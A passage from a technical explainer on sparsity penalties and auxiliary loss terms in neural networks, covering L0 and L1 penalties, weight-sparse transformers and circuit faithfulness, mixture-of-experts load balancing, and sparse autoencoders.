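An L0 penalty would add λ for any nonzero a, whatever its size. The best choice would then be to leave z unchanged if 0.5z² is more than λ, and otherwise to set a to zero. For λ = 0.2, the penalties compare as follows:

| Penalty | z = 1 | z = 0.5 | z = 0.15 |
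|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, λa² | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| L1, λ\|a\| | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| L0, λ if a is not zero | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Shrinking the activation from 1 to 0.8 adds 0.02 to the task loss and makes nothing sparser. A network can also lower the L1 penalty without setting anything to zero. If it halves every activation in a layer and doubles the weights that the next layer applies to them, the penalty falls by half and the output stays the same. Weight decay discourages this rescaling, but the possibility is a good reason to report the L0 count as well as the L1 sum.

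Plain gradient descent also tends to step over zero instead of landing on it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and λ = 0.2, each step of the penalty moves a value by 0.02, so 0.01 becomes −0.01 and then 0.01 again. Programs avoid this by applying soft thresholding after each step, or by using an activation function that outputs exact zeros, usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

### Gates and top-k limits

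Louizos, Welling and Kingma proposed a smooth substitute for L0 in 2017. Their method multiplies each weight by a random gate that can be exactly zero, and training adjusts the probability that the gate is open (nonzero). The penalty is the expected number of open gates. If 1,000 gates are each open with probability 0.3, the expected number is 300, and lowering one probability to 0.29 lowers the total to 299.99. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the penalty, which doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

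A top-k limit is simpler. The program keeps the k values with the largest magnitudes and sets the rest to zero. Given 1 and 0.15 with k = 1, it keeps the 1 at full size. The developer has no λ to tune and knows in advance how many values will be nonzero.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram et al., 2025) compared the two methods on a toy language task. The gates gave slightly higher loss at every level of sparsity. Under strong penalties, the model often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so the researchers had to set a minimum value for the penalty.

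### L1 penalties on activations

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The feed-forward layers contain most of the weights, so zeros there save the most computation.

Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters with ReLU and a plain L1 penalty. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, each feed-forward layer has 5,632 neurons. A penalty with λ = 0.00002 reduced the average number active for each token from 911 to fewer than 30, while average accuracy on seven reasoning tasks fell from 46.4% to 46.2%. The 2-billion-parameter model lost 0.3 points of accuracy and ran 20.5% faster.

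The penalty reduced activity unevenly across tokens. Predictable fragments of web addresses activated the fewest neurons, while informative words such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde" activated the most. Even at the highest λ, which left less than one active neuron on average, a few tokens still activated several hundred. Performance began to decline when fewer than about 0.5% of neurons were active.

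L1 with ReLU can also produce dead neurons. ReLU has a slope of zero for negative inputs, so a neuron whose input is negative on every example gets no gradient and cannot recover. Cetin and colleagues report early results in which measures against dead neurons improved their sparsest models.

Most recent language models use a smoother function called SiLU, which brings negative inputs close to zero but not exactly to zero. Researchers at Meta found that an L1 penalty alone produced little sparsity in such a model and made the model worse. In *Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating*, Lomeli, Groudiev and colleagues (2026) therefore took partly trained models and replaced SiLU with a function that is identical for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. They then continued training with an L1 penalty and a target for the share of zeros. After each step, they multiplied λ by 1.03 if the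 share was below the target and divided it by 1.03 if it was above.

In a model with 0.81 billion parameters, changing the function alone made 69% of the activations zero and raised the loss by 0.36%. With the penalty as well, and a target of 90%, 89% of the activations were zero and the loss rose by 0.68%. The dense comparison model had the same amount of extra training, so these are fair measurements of lost capability. At 5.79 billion parameters, the loss rose by only 0.54%. The average score on 12 benchmarks fell by 0.4 points, but by 1.6 points when the team applied the method to Qwen3-1.7B, a public model from Alibaba.

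Both teams wanted faster models. Their results show that large language models can process any one token without most of their feed-forward activations. But a rarely active neuron can still have thousands of connections, so a short list of active neurons doesn't explain how the model reached its answer.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

To explain a model's behaviour, researchers often look for a circuit, the part of the network that carries out a particular task. A post from the OpenAI team, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, distinguishes features that are rarely active from features that have few connections to one another. Setting most weights to zero guarantees few connections, but according to the post, it greatly increases the compute needed for training.

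Gao and colleagues trained small transformers, most of them with 8 layers, on about 35 billion tokens of Python code written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Of those tokens, 10 billion were deliberately simple and repetitive. After every AdamW update, the training program keeps only the largest entries of each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. Training starts with a dense model, and the number of nonzero weights falls to its target over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A similar limit leaves one activation in four nonzero at many points in the network.

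This is a hard limit rather than a penalty, so training minimises ordinary cross-entropy, with no λ and no gradient that favours zeros. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again, because AdamW still updates it and the update may be large enough to put it back among the largest entries.

To measure interpretability, the team wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a pruning algorithm searches for the smallest sufficient circuit. The circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the points where layers read and write information. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Each node gets an on–off switch, and a node that is off outputs its average activation over the pretraining data. The algorithm trains the switches to minimise

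task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

This work uses an L0 penalty to search for circuits, not to train the model. The switches also have no useful slope, so the program substitutes the slope of a smooth curve when it computes gradients. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% on the right answer.

At equal pretraining loss, the circuits in sparse models had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in dense models. Switching off only a circuit's nodes badly damaged the full model's performance on the task, which is evidence that the model relies on them.

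The team also worked out three circuits by hand, each of which took a researcher about a day. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The team could only partly understand a circuit that tracks whether a variable is a string or a set.

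The third circuit is the best evidence that a small circuit can be informative. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The team predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. A correct prediction about new inputs is less likely to arise by chance than a small edge count. But the team chose these three circuits because they looked simple, so they are weak evidence of how understandable a typical circuit is.

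Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and use as dense models of comparable ability. Better training methods could reduce this, since many neurons die, but much of the extra compute is due to the hardware. An H100, a common AI chip, is about 16 times as fast at multiplying dense blocks of numbers as at other arithmetic, and scattered nonzero weights don't form dense blocks. Training also computes gradients for all the weights that are zero. Gao and colleagues conclude that models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the capabilities of the best dense ones.

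Model size affects the trade-off between circuit size and loss. In a model of fixed size, fewer nonzero weights produce smaller circuits but higher loss, which is a move along the Pareto frontier. If the number of nonzero weights stays fixed while the model gets wider, both circuit size and loss improve, so the frontier moves. A wider model has fewer nonzero weights per neuron and more possible positions for them. Longer training lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. This approach has not yet been scaled beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

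Because of these limits, the team also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate each layer's activations between the two. This training did use auxiliary terms. One penalises translation errors, and two others use KL divergence to keep the output close to the dense model's when a computation starts in one model and finishes in the other. In one test, the team changed the sparse model's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated that change across the bridge, which sharply raised the dense model's probability of a single quotation mark. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect.

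### Tests of whether the circuits are faithful

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task the same way the full model does. The pruning algorithm rewards small size and low task loss, neither of which guarantees faithfulness.

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained two-layer models on simple English stories and repeated the comparison. All three sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of the three tasks. On the third, only two of them did, and the difference was smaller. Drori then looked for cases where the circuit behaved differently from the model.

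In one nonsense task, the circuit had to output "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after one about a boy. Pruning found circuits of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, while the real task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so pruning had apparently assembled a mechanism from parts used for other tasks.

Drori also found nodes that changed function after pruning. One node was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned circuit. An attention head attended mainly to the name in the sentence in the full model, but equally to every word in the circuit.

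The most worrying test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the right pronoun matches the first name's gender. Drori pruned only on sentences with one male and one female name, so choosing the pronoun opposite to the second name's gender worked just as well. The full model cannot have relied on this wrong rule, because it was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced circuits that followed the wrong rule and almost always failed on same-gender sentences.

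Gao and colleagues had already conceded that their circuits don't meet a stricter standard called causal scrubbing, which requires that the activation of any supposedly irrelevant node can be replaced with its value on some other input. They defended using averages instead, arguing that unnatural activations should harm performance much more often than help it, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. Drori's nonsense task is evidence against this defence, because a search over many nodes can find the rare combinations that help.

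This isn't a direct refutation, though, because Drori set the discarded nodes to zero instead of their averages. Drori chose zero because it usually gave smaller circuits, but accepts that averages might have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. One commenter on the post praised the evidence that nodes change their behaviour, but was surprised about the circuit sizes because they had generally found that averages gave smaller circuits. Another suggested letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to switch off, so that a circuit could not depend on a convenient combination.

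These results are good reason to distrust an individual pruned circuit unless someone has checked it against the full model, as the OpenAI team did with long lists. They do not settle whether sparse training makes the model itself simpler. Both sides of the 16-fold comparison used the same pruning method, but a faithful method might give a different ratio, and Drori proposes repeating the comparison with one.

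The ratio also depends on what researchers count. The OpenAI team counted edges, and a sparse model has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits in most cases, so counting edges doesn't fully explain the advantage. However, *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports the opposite for an image-recognition transformer with pruned weights. Circuits in the dense model used 7.3% of its attention heads and feed-forward units, and circuits in the pruned models used 0.45 to 1.52 percentage points more. In a larger version of the model, circuits in the pruned models had 3.1 to 8.7 times fewer weights but made up a slightly larger share of the weights that remained. Removing weights from a trained model therefore may not simplify its computation, even when its circuits have fewer weights.

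### Explaining one weight at a time

Another way to test sparse models is to study individual weights instead of circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. They gave the most affected passages to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe where the weight matters. For example, a function might return true whenever the current token is "import" or "from".

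They then removed the weight everywhere except where the function returned true, and measured how much of the lost performance came back. They also tested the reverse, keeping the weight only where the function returned false. For example, if removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the function returns true leaves a rise of 0.0001, those positions account for 90% of the effect. Restoring it at all the other positions should then recover very little. A weight passed if the positions where its function returned true accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the other positions accounted for at most 25%, and the function returned true on no more than half of the text.

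The table gives the percentage of nonzero feed-forward weights that passed. The strictest test required a reliably high average score over ten new samples of text.

| Model | Text used to write the function | New text | Strictest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse Python model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense story model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
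| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The two story models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same text. The sparse model's pass rate was 1.6 times the dense model's on the original text and 6.4 times on the strictest test, which suggests that many explanations of dense weights fit only the text used to write them. The four models ranked in the same order whichever of four language models wrote the functions, but the percentages varied by up to about 30 points, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages. The abstract's figure of 12 to 31% of weights with a short explanation is higher than the two sparse models' results on the strictest test.

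Weights with large effects were easier to explain. About a quarter of the high-impact weights in the sparse models passed the strictest test, while the dense models had few high-impact weights. In the Python model, one neuron that responds to numbers has nine nonzero input weights, several of which respond to numbers of different lengths. A neuron-level label such as "detects digits" would leave out this detail.

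The method shows when a weight matters but not what it computes. It also misses any weight whose role depends on meaning or distant text. The most common kind of function tests a single token, and longer ones rarely test more than two or three adjacent tokens. So the evidence favours sparse training, but most of the nonzero weights in these very small models still have no reliable explanation.

### Sparse attention after training

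Developers can also add sparsity to a model that already works. In each attention head, a token can draw information from any earlier token, and each of these links is an edge. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, put a random gate on every edge. The gate's probability of being open depends on the same vectors that the head uses to compare the two tokens:

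P(open) = σ(q · k)

Here q and k are the vectors for the two tokens, and σ is a function that converts any number to a probability. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of edges, so it can serve as a smooth substitute for L0 in training, as in the 2017 method. The gate can be open for one sentence and closed for another, unlike a weight fixed at zero.

Training minimises the expected number of edges while keeping the next-token loss below a target. It enforces this limit with GECO, Rezende and Viola's multiplier method. An additional KL term keeps the outputs close to the original model's.

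Draye and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 (124 million parameters) and the open model OLMo-7B (7 billion). GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its attention edges and OLMo kept 0.44%. The team allowed a small increase in pretraining loss, although they describe the original loss as retained in the abstract. GPT-2's loss rose from 3.48 to 3.501, and OLMo's rose about 2%, from 2.24 to 2.287. OLMo's benchmark scores stayed close to the original's. The team compared the sparse models with the originals, not with dense models given the same extra training, so the true drop in capability could be somewhat larger.

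The circuits that explained 90% of the model's preference for the right answer had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges than those in the dense models. When GPT-2 had to copy a letter from earlier in a sequence, the circuit shrank from 61 heads to 9. The remaining heads mostly followed a recognisable pattern in which each token attends to one earlier position. The team tried replacing the unused components with both zeros and averages, and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. Drori's results suggest that choosing for size this way could favour less faithful circuits, although the team did the same for the dense models.

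This method is far more efficient than training a weight-sparse model. It starts with a model that has already learned its skills through efficient dense training. It leaves the feed-forward layers and nearly everything else in the model dense, so knowledge stored there can survive. The remaining attention edges also vary with the input, so the model can still use many different connections over a whole document. A model with 99.9% of its weights fixed at zero can't use the corresponding connections on any input, and has to learn its skills with the remaining weights.

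The two figures are also not directly comparable, because OpenAI's factor of 100 to 1,000 is the extra compute needed to match a dense model, while the 2% for OLMo is a rise in loss after a short period of additional training. Sparse attention also explains less of the model than sparse weights do. It makes it clearer which tokens exchange information, but the dense weights that process the information are as hard to interpret as before. It is still unknown whether using sparse attention from the start of training would produce simpler circuits.

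### Training a model together with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few entries from a learned dictionary. Researchers normally train the autoencoder after the model is finished. When they train the two together, they add the autoencoder's errors to the model's loss, so that the model learns activations that are easier to break down into dictionary entries.

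In a small test of this idea, researchers trained a 4-layer model with activation vectors of 64 numbers to predict the next character in Shakespeare. They placed autoencoders before and after every layer and aimed for about 10 active dictionary entries. The added term combined the error in reconstructing the activations with a penalty on the number and size of active entries. They divided the reconstruction error by the size of the activations so that the model could not reduce it by shrinking all its activations.

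After training, the researchers discarded these autoencoders and trained new ones. This was a sensible check, since the originals were trained alongside the model and their results might have been misleadingly good. They then replaced the model's activations with the new autoencoders' reconstructions and measured how much the next-character loss rose. With about 50 active entries, the loss rose less at every point in the network than it did for a model trained without the term. Across ten pairs of models, the improvement was reliable at most layers, but at one layer the term sometimes made the result worse.

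The models trained with the term also had slightly lower next-character loss. However, the Shakespeare text is so small that the models read it many times and easily overfit, and almost any regularization can help when that happens. The result therefore probably doesn't mean that the term would leave a large language model's performance unharmed. Larger values of λ eventually harmed performance. Training an autoencoder at every layer would also add a great deal of computation in a large model.

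Better reconstruction with few dictionary entries is only a proxy for interpretability. A model could score better by combining several concepts in one entry, which would make the entry harder to understand. The researchers saw no sign of this when they worked with the features, but they did not measure whether people could understand the features better.

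## The load-balancing loss in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model is sparse by design. It replaces a transformer's feed-forward layers with groups of smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few experts from each group for each token. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion per token. The extra parameters help only if different tokens use different experts, which training on next-token prediction alone doesn't guarantee. Developers first addressed this by adding an auxiliary term to the loss, but several now do most of the balancing outside the loss.

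### The router and why it collapses

A small layer called the router gives each expert a score for the current token and, in the classic design, converts the scores into probabilities. The model runs the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds their outputs, each multiplied by its probability:

y = Σ pᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over the k chosen experts

Here x is the token's activation vector, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and pᵢ(x) is the probability the router assigns to that expert. Selecting the top k experts provides no useful gradient. According to *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026), a router without a balance loss gets its gradient only through the numbers that multiply the chosen experts' outputs.

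An expert that happens to be slightly better early in training gets more tokens, so it gets more updates and improves faster, and the router then sends it even more tokens. The other experts barely train. Imbalance also wastes hardware, because developers of large models put experts on different chips, and the other chips have to wait for the busiest one.

### The standard term

Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, used a simple balance term in Google models that send each token to one expert:

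L_balance = α N Σ fᵢPᵢ

N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens in the batch that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability that the router gives to expert i over the batch. The weight of the term is α. With four experts, and leaving out α, the term has these values:

| Routing | Shares f | Mean probabilities P | N Σ fᵢPᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.25 each | 0.25 each | 1 |
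| Skewed | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, 0 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Total collapse | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 4 |

The shares are counts and have no slope, so the gradient reaches the router only through P. The slope with respect to Pᵢ is αNfᵢ, which in the skewed case is 2α for the busiest expert, α for the next two and zero for the idle one. Training therefore lowers the busiest expert's probability most, and the idle expert's probability rises because the probabilities must sum to 1. When the shares are even, the slopes are equal and cancel out.

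Fedus and colleagues tried values of α from 0.1 down to 0.00001 and chose 0.01, which balanced the load quickly without disturbing the main loss. With 128 experts, this value adds 0.01 to the loss when routing is even and 1.28 when routing collapses completely onto one expert.

They also state that even routing minimises the term. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) disagrees, and an example with two experts confirms the objection. Suppose three-quarters of the tokens go to the first expert with a probability barely above 0.5, and the rest go to the second with a probability of 1. The shares are 0.75 and 0.25, but the mean probabilities are about 0.375 and 0.625. The term is then 2 × (0.75 × 0.375 + 0.25 × 0.625), or about 0.875, which is lower than its value of 1 for even routing. The term is a good proxy for balance only when the shares and the mean probabilities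 roughly agree.

### How balance can oppose the task

Suppose a batch contains only Python code, and two of the four experts are the best at code. If those two each get half the tokens, the term is 4 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2. Its gradient pushes tokens towards the other two experts, even though this would make the predictions worse. PCGrad is designed to remove this kind of gradient conflict.

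Wang, Gao and colleagues measured the trade-off at DeepSeek by varying α from 0 to 0.01 (*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, 2024). Routing collapsed onto a few experts when α was low, while high values balanced the load well but made the model noticeably worse at predicting text.

A balance penalty can also spread the work over experts that the task doesn't need. *Provably Learning Mixtures of Linear Experts* (2026) tested this with small models whose experts are linear formulas. Models trained without the penalty kept their accuracy when researchers removed the surplus experts, but strongly balanced models needed nearly all their experts. The penalty also made some training runs less likely to succeed, even when the data came from a process that used its components equally.

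### Balancing without a loss term

Wang and colleagues removed the balance term and gave each expert a bias bᵢ, a number that the training program adds to the expert's score sᵢ when it chooses the top k. The bias affects only the choice. The original score sᵢ still multiplies the expert's output. After each batch the program counts the tokens that each expert received and updates the bias:

new bᵢ = bᵢ + u × sign(average load − load of expert i)

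The step u is usually 0.001. Suppose a token scores 0.620 for an overloaded expert and 0.615 for an underloaded one. After three batches the biases are −0.003 and +0.003, so the biased scores are 0.617 and 0.618, and the token moves to the underloaded expert. A token that scores 0.9 and 0.2 stays with the overloaded one. The procedure resembles the multiplier update in constrained training, except that a multiplier works through the gradient of a penalty and the bias has no gradient.

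Wang and colleagues measured balance by how far the busiest expert's load exceeded an equal share, averaged over the layers. They measured prediction by perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy, where lower is better.

| Total parameters | Method | Perplexity | Busiest expert's excess load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Balance loss, α = 0.001 | 9.56 | 72% |
| 1 billion | Bias | 9.50 | 4% |
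| 3 billion | Balance loss, α = 0.001 | 7.97 | 52% |
| 3 billion | Bias | 7.92 | 4% |

The bias improves balance greatly but perplexity only slightly, by the equivalent of about 0.006 in cross-entropy at both sizes. The team gives no figures for variation between runs. In a separate test with softmax probabilities, they set α to the value with the lowest perplexity. The perplexities were then almost identical, 9.604 with the loss and 9.599 with the bias, but the excess load was 94% with the loss and 3% with the bias. So the bias clearly gives better balance at the same quality, but the evidence that it makes a better language model is weak.

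The program must use loads from earlier batches, because a choice based on the current text could leak information about later tokens. An older method, Expert Choice, has this flaw. Each expert picks its own tokens, which balances the load perfectly, but whether it picks a token depends partly on the tokens that come after. Wang and colleagues calculate that a nine-layer model with 16 experts, two per token on average, could leak more than 50 bits per token this way, enough to identify the next word. When they made each expert choose from 512 tokens at a time instead of 8,192, the loss fell by about 10%, a possible sign of leakage. Shuffling the tokens before the choice made this drop smaller.

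DeepSeek then used the bias method in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that V3 kept a very weak balance loss to prevent extreme imbalance within a single sequence, although people sometimes describe the model as having none.

### The batch over which the load must balance

Wang and colleagues compared a balance loss defined over a single sequence with a bias that responded to the load over a whole batch, so their comparison changed both the balancing method and the amount of data over which load was measured. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated these two changes in *Demons in the Detail*.

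Developers split each training batch into micro-batches, which different chips process in parallel. A micro-batch often holds only a few sequences, usually from one subject, and most training software computed the balance loss separately for each micro-batch. In the code example, a second micro-batch might contain legal text, whose tokens split evenly between the other two experts. Computed separately, the term is 2 for each micro-batch, which indicates poor balance. Computed over both together, it is 1, which indicates perfect balance, because every expert receives a quarter of the tokens.

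Qiu and colleagues, most of them in Alibaba's Qwen team, made the chips share their values of fᵢ before computing the loss. This takes little communication, since each chip shares only one number per expert. They tested the change on a model with 3.4 billion parameters, of which 0.6 billion are active for each token.

| Method | Sequences over which load is measured | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
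| Balance loss | 4 | 8.167 | 41.63% |
| Balance loss | 512 | 8.038 | 43.48% |
| Bias | 4 | 8.521 | 41.30% |
| Bias | 512 | 8.080 | 42.74% |

Measuring the load over more sequences helped both methods, and the bias did worse than the loss at each batch size. The bias models also used a different function to compute the router's scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bias. Still, the results suggest that the gradient of the balance loss isn't the main problem. Requiring every few sequences to use all the experts equally did more harm, and a bias can enforce that requirement too.

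According to Qiu and colleagues, DeepSeek also found in its V3 experiments that the bias and a loss computed over the whole batch gave similar results. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) reports instead that DeepSeek found the bias alone did worse than the loss and that combining them worked best.

Nearly all the gain comes from measuring the load on a wider mix of subjects, rather than from the less noisy estimate that more tokens give. Qiu and colleagues tested this by computing the loss on random tokens from the whole batch, but only as many as a micro-batch contains. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as good as with the full batch. Tuning the weight of the loss, α, helped much less. With the micro-batch loss, cutting α from 0.008 to 0.004 lowered perplexity only from 8.167 to 8.154, and cutting it to 0.001 gave 8.159.

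Larger models also improved with whole-batch balancing. At 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 5.778 to 5.603 and the score on a set of school mathematics problems rose from 48% to 54%, though a test in Chinese showed no gain. Switching to whole-batch balancing during training helped less than using it from the start, apparently because early routing patterns are hard to undo. A small model that switched a tenth of the way through training finished with a perplexity of 7.283, compared with 7.199 for one that used it from the start and 7.383 for one that never did.

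Whole-batch balancing slows training because individual chips can still get uneven loads. In a 43-billion-parameter model, it increased the time per step from 1.55 to 1.64 seconds. Adding back a micro-batch loss at 1% of the main balance loss's weight cut this to 1.59 seconds and raised perplexity only from 5.779 to 5.795.

### Whether the experts specialise

Balanced loads do not show that the experts do different jobs. *Taming Sparsely Activated Transformer with Stochastic Experts* (2021) found that a balance loss cut the load imbalance in two small Switch models from about 10% to under 0.4%. Routing confidence did not increase, and the researchers concluded that the router was still assigning inputs more or less at random.

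Qiu and colleagues found much clearer specialisation with whole-batch balancing than with micro-batch balancing. They recorded how often the router selected each expert for text from different subjects. With micro-batch balancing, no expert's frequency exceeded 0.15 on code or mathematics, and nearly all experts had the same frequency on English literature. With whole-batch balancing, many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics. Chinese law, Chinese literature and general Chinese text shared many of their most-used experts, few of which were among the most used for code. The router also gave the selected experts higher scores. Since the balance loss favours even scores, Qiu and colleagues take this as a sign that the language task had more influence on routing.

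They call this specialisation interpretable, which is true in the limited sense that a researcher can use it to choose which experts to examine when the model works on mathematics. But they measured only how often the model selects each expert, and an expert it often selects for mathematical text might be processing digits, punctuation or the layout of equations.

### What open-weight models used in 2026

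Several developers who published their models' weights in 2026 combined a bias with a weak loss. DeepSeek-V4 uses a bias step of 0.001 and a loss within each sequence with a weight of 0.0001. In the first three expert layers of the largest version, a fixed formula assigns experts according to the token's identity, so those layers have no learned routing to balance. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), which uses 22 of its 512 experts for each token, has the same bias step and a standard balance loss, also with a weight of 0.0001, a hundredth of what Fedus and colleagues chose.

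The American company Arcee changed the bias update. Its *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) observes that a bias updated in fixed steps can never settle. If the ideal bias is 0.0004 and the step is 0.001, the bias keeps jumping between 0 and 0.001. Arcee suspects that this makes training unstable, especially with many experts, so it smooths the updates with momentum and softly limits their size. It also keeps a loss that balances load within each sequence. Wang and colleagues had tried steps proportional to the imbalance, which can let the bias settle, and found slightly better balance but no better perplexity. They used only 64 routed experts, however, so their result is weak evidence about models with hundreds.

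Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 removes the step. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token. The review says it sets each bias directly to the value that would give the expert its target load, a method called quantile balancing. *MoE World Tour*, a series of technical posts, derives a simple version. With eight tokens, four experts and an average of one expert per token, each expert should get two tokens. This version sorts each expert's eight scores and uses the third-highest as a threshold, so exactly two tokens exceed it. Kimi K3 estimates its thresholds from histograms because an exact calculation over millions of tokens on many machines would be impractical.

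*Exact Quantile Balancing and Load-Error Injection for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows how to compute the exact value over the whole batch. It also adds a correction for uneven loads directly to the router's gradients, which balanced loads better than the standard loss at similar quality. The researchers tested only one model size and one random seed.

Routing can still cause problems with any of these methods. DeepSeek reports that it traced sudden jumps in the loss while training V4 to extreme activations in the expert layers, and that routing seemed to make them worse. To counter the jumps, it temporarily chose experts using a slightly older copy of the model's weights after each one.

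### When a controller can replace a term

The balance loss was meant to keep every expert in training and every chip busy. Software can keep the chips busy without changing the model. Kimi K3's training software copies busy experts onto several chips so that each chip gets the same number of tokens. *UltraEP* (2026) describes another system that changes only where the computation runs. With this system, a large training run was on average 9.6% faster than without balancing, and the training loss fell as expected.

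The bias handles the first purpose. It works like a thermostat, adjusting a setting when a measured quantity differs from its target. Removing the term from the objective means the developer no longer has to weigh the desired property against the task in a single sum. Enforcing the property still has drawbacks, because the bias changes which experts process a token, and a badly chosen target can do more harm than a penalty.

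A controller of this kind needs a quantity the program can measure exactly and a setting that reliably changes it. Expert load meets both conditions, and so does the number of active units, which a top-k limit fixes without a penalty term. Honesty meets neither condition, because a program cannot count lies exactly.

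## Sparsity terms in tools that explain a trained model

The terms described so far change the model that people use, so they can reduce its capabilities. Researchers can avoid this by leaving the trained model's weights unchanged and training a second model to describe it, with a loss term that keeps the description short. However, a shorter description usually reproduces the model less accurately.

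### The sparse autoencoder objective

Language models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common hypothesis is that each concept has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions for the few concepts present. At the word "Canada", these might include "country", "North America" and "noun". A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the directions. From an activation vector x it computes

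f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each number in f is called a latent, and each column of W_dec is the direction that belongs to one latent. The function σ sets most latents to zero. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the usual training loss as

L = |x − x̂|² + λS(f) + L_aux

The reconstruction error replaces the task loss, S penalises active latents, and L_aux contains any other terms. A larger λ leaves fewer latents active but raises the error, so a sweep over λ shows the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. Researchers have mostly judged new designs by whether they improve this trade-off.

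### Three answers to shrinkage

Early sparse autoencoders used ReLU for σ and an L1 penalty for S, which shrinks the latents that should stay active. This happens because the same mechanism sets both which latents are active and how large they are. Suppose the input to σ for some latent is 1 when its concept is present and anything up to 0.3 when it is absent. ReLU passes the smaller positive values through as false positives. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes them but also cuts the true value from 1 to 0.7. Three newer designs separate the choice of active latents from their size.

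| Design | How it chooses the active latents | Sparsity term |
|---|---|---|
| Gated | A separate gating calculation | L1, on the gating calculation only |
| TopK | It keeps the k largest | None |
| JumpReLU | It keeps values above a learned threshold | L0 |

With a threshold of 0.3, JumpReLU outputs 1 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

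The L0 count has no slope with respect to the threshold on any single example, but its average over many examples changes smoothly. Raising the threshold slightly switches off the activations just above it, and each one switched off adds to the reconstruction error and lowers the penalty by λ. Training estimates both effects from activations in a narrow window around the threshold. If a latent otherwise reconstructs its concept perfectly, switching off an activation of size θ adds θ² to the error. The threshold then settles where θ² = λ, so θ = 0.2 when λ = 0.04. The penalty acts only on the thresholds, so the rest of the autoencoder trains only on reconstruction.

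Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared the three designs on Google's Gemma 2 9B, using autoencoders with about 131,000 latents. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU reconstructed activations more accurately than the gated design and at least as well as TopK. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the gated design as an improvement on plain L1 at equal sparsity. Despite the differences in reconstruction accuracy, people and language models interpreted randomly chosen latents from the three designs about equally well.

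### Dead latents and the terms that revive them

Like ReLU neurons that are never active, latents that TopK never selects get no gradient. These dead latents waste part of the dictionary.

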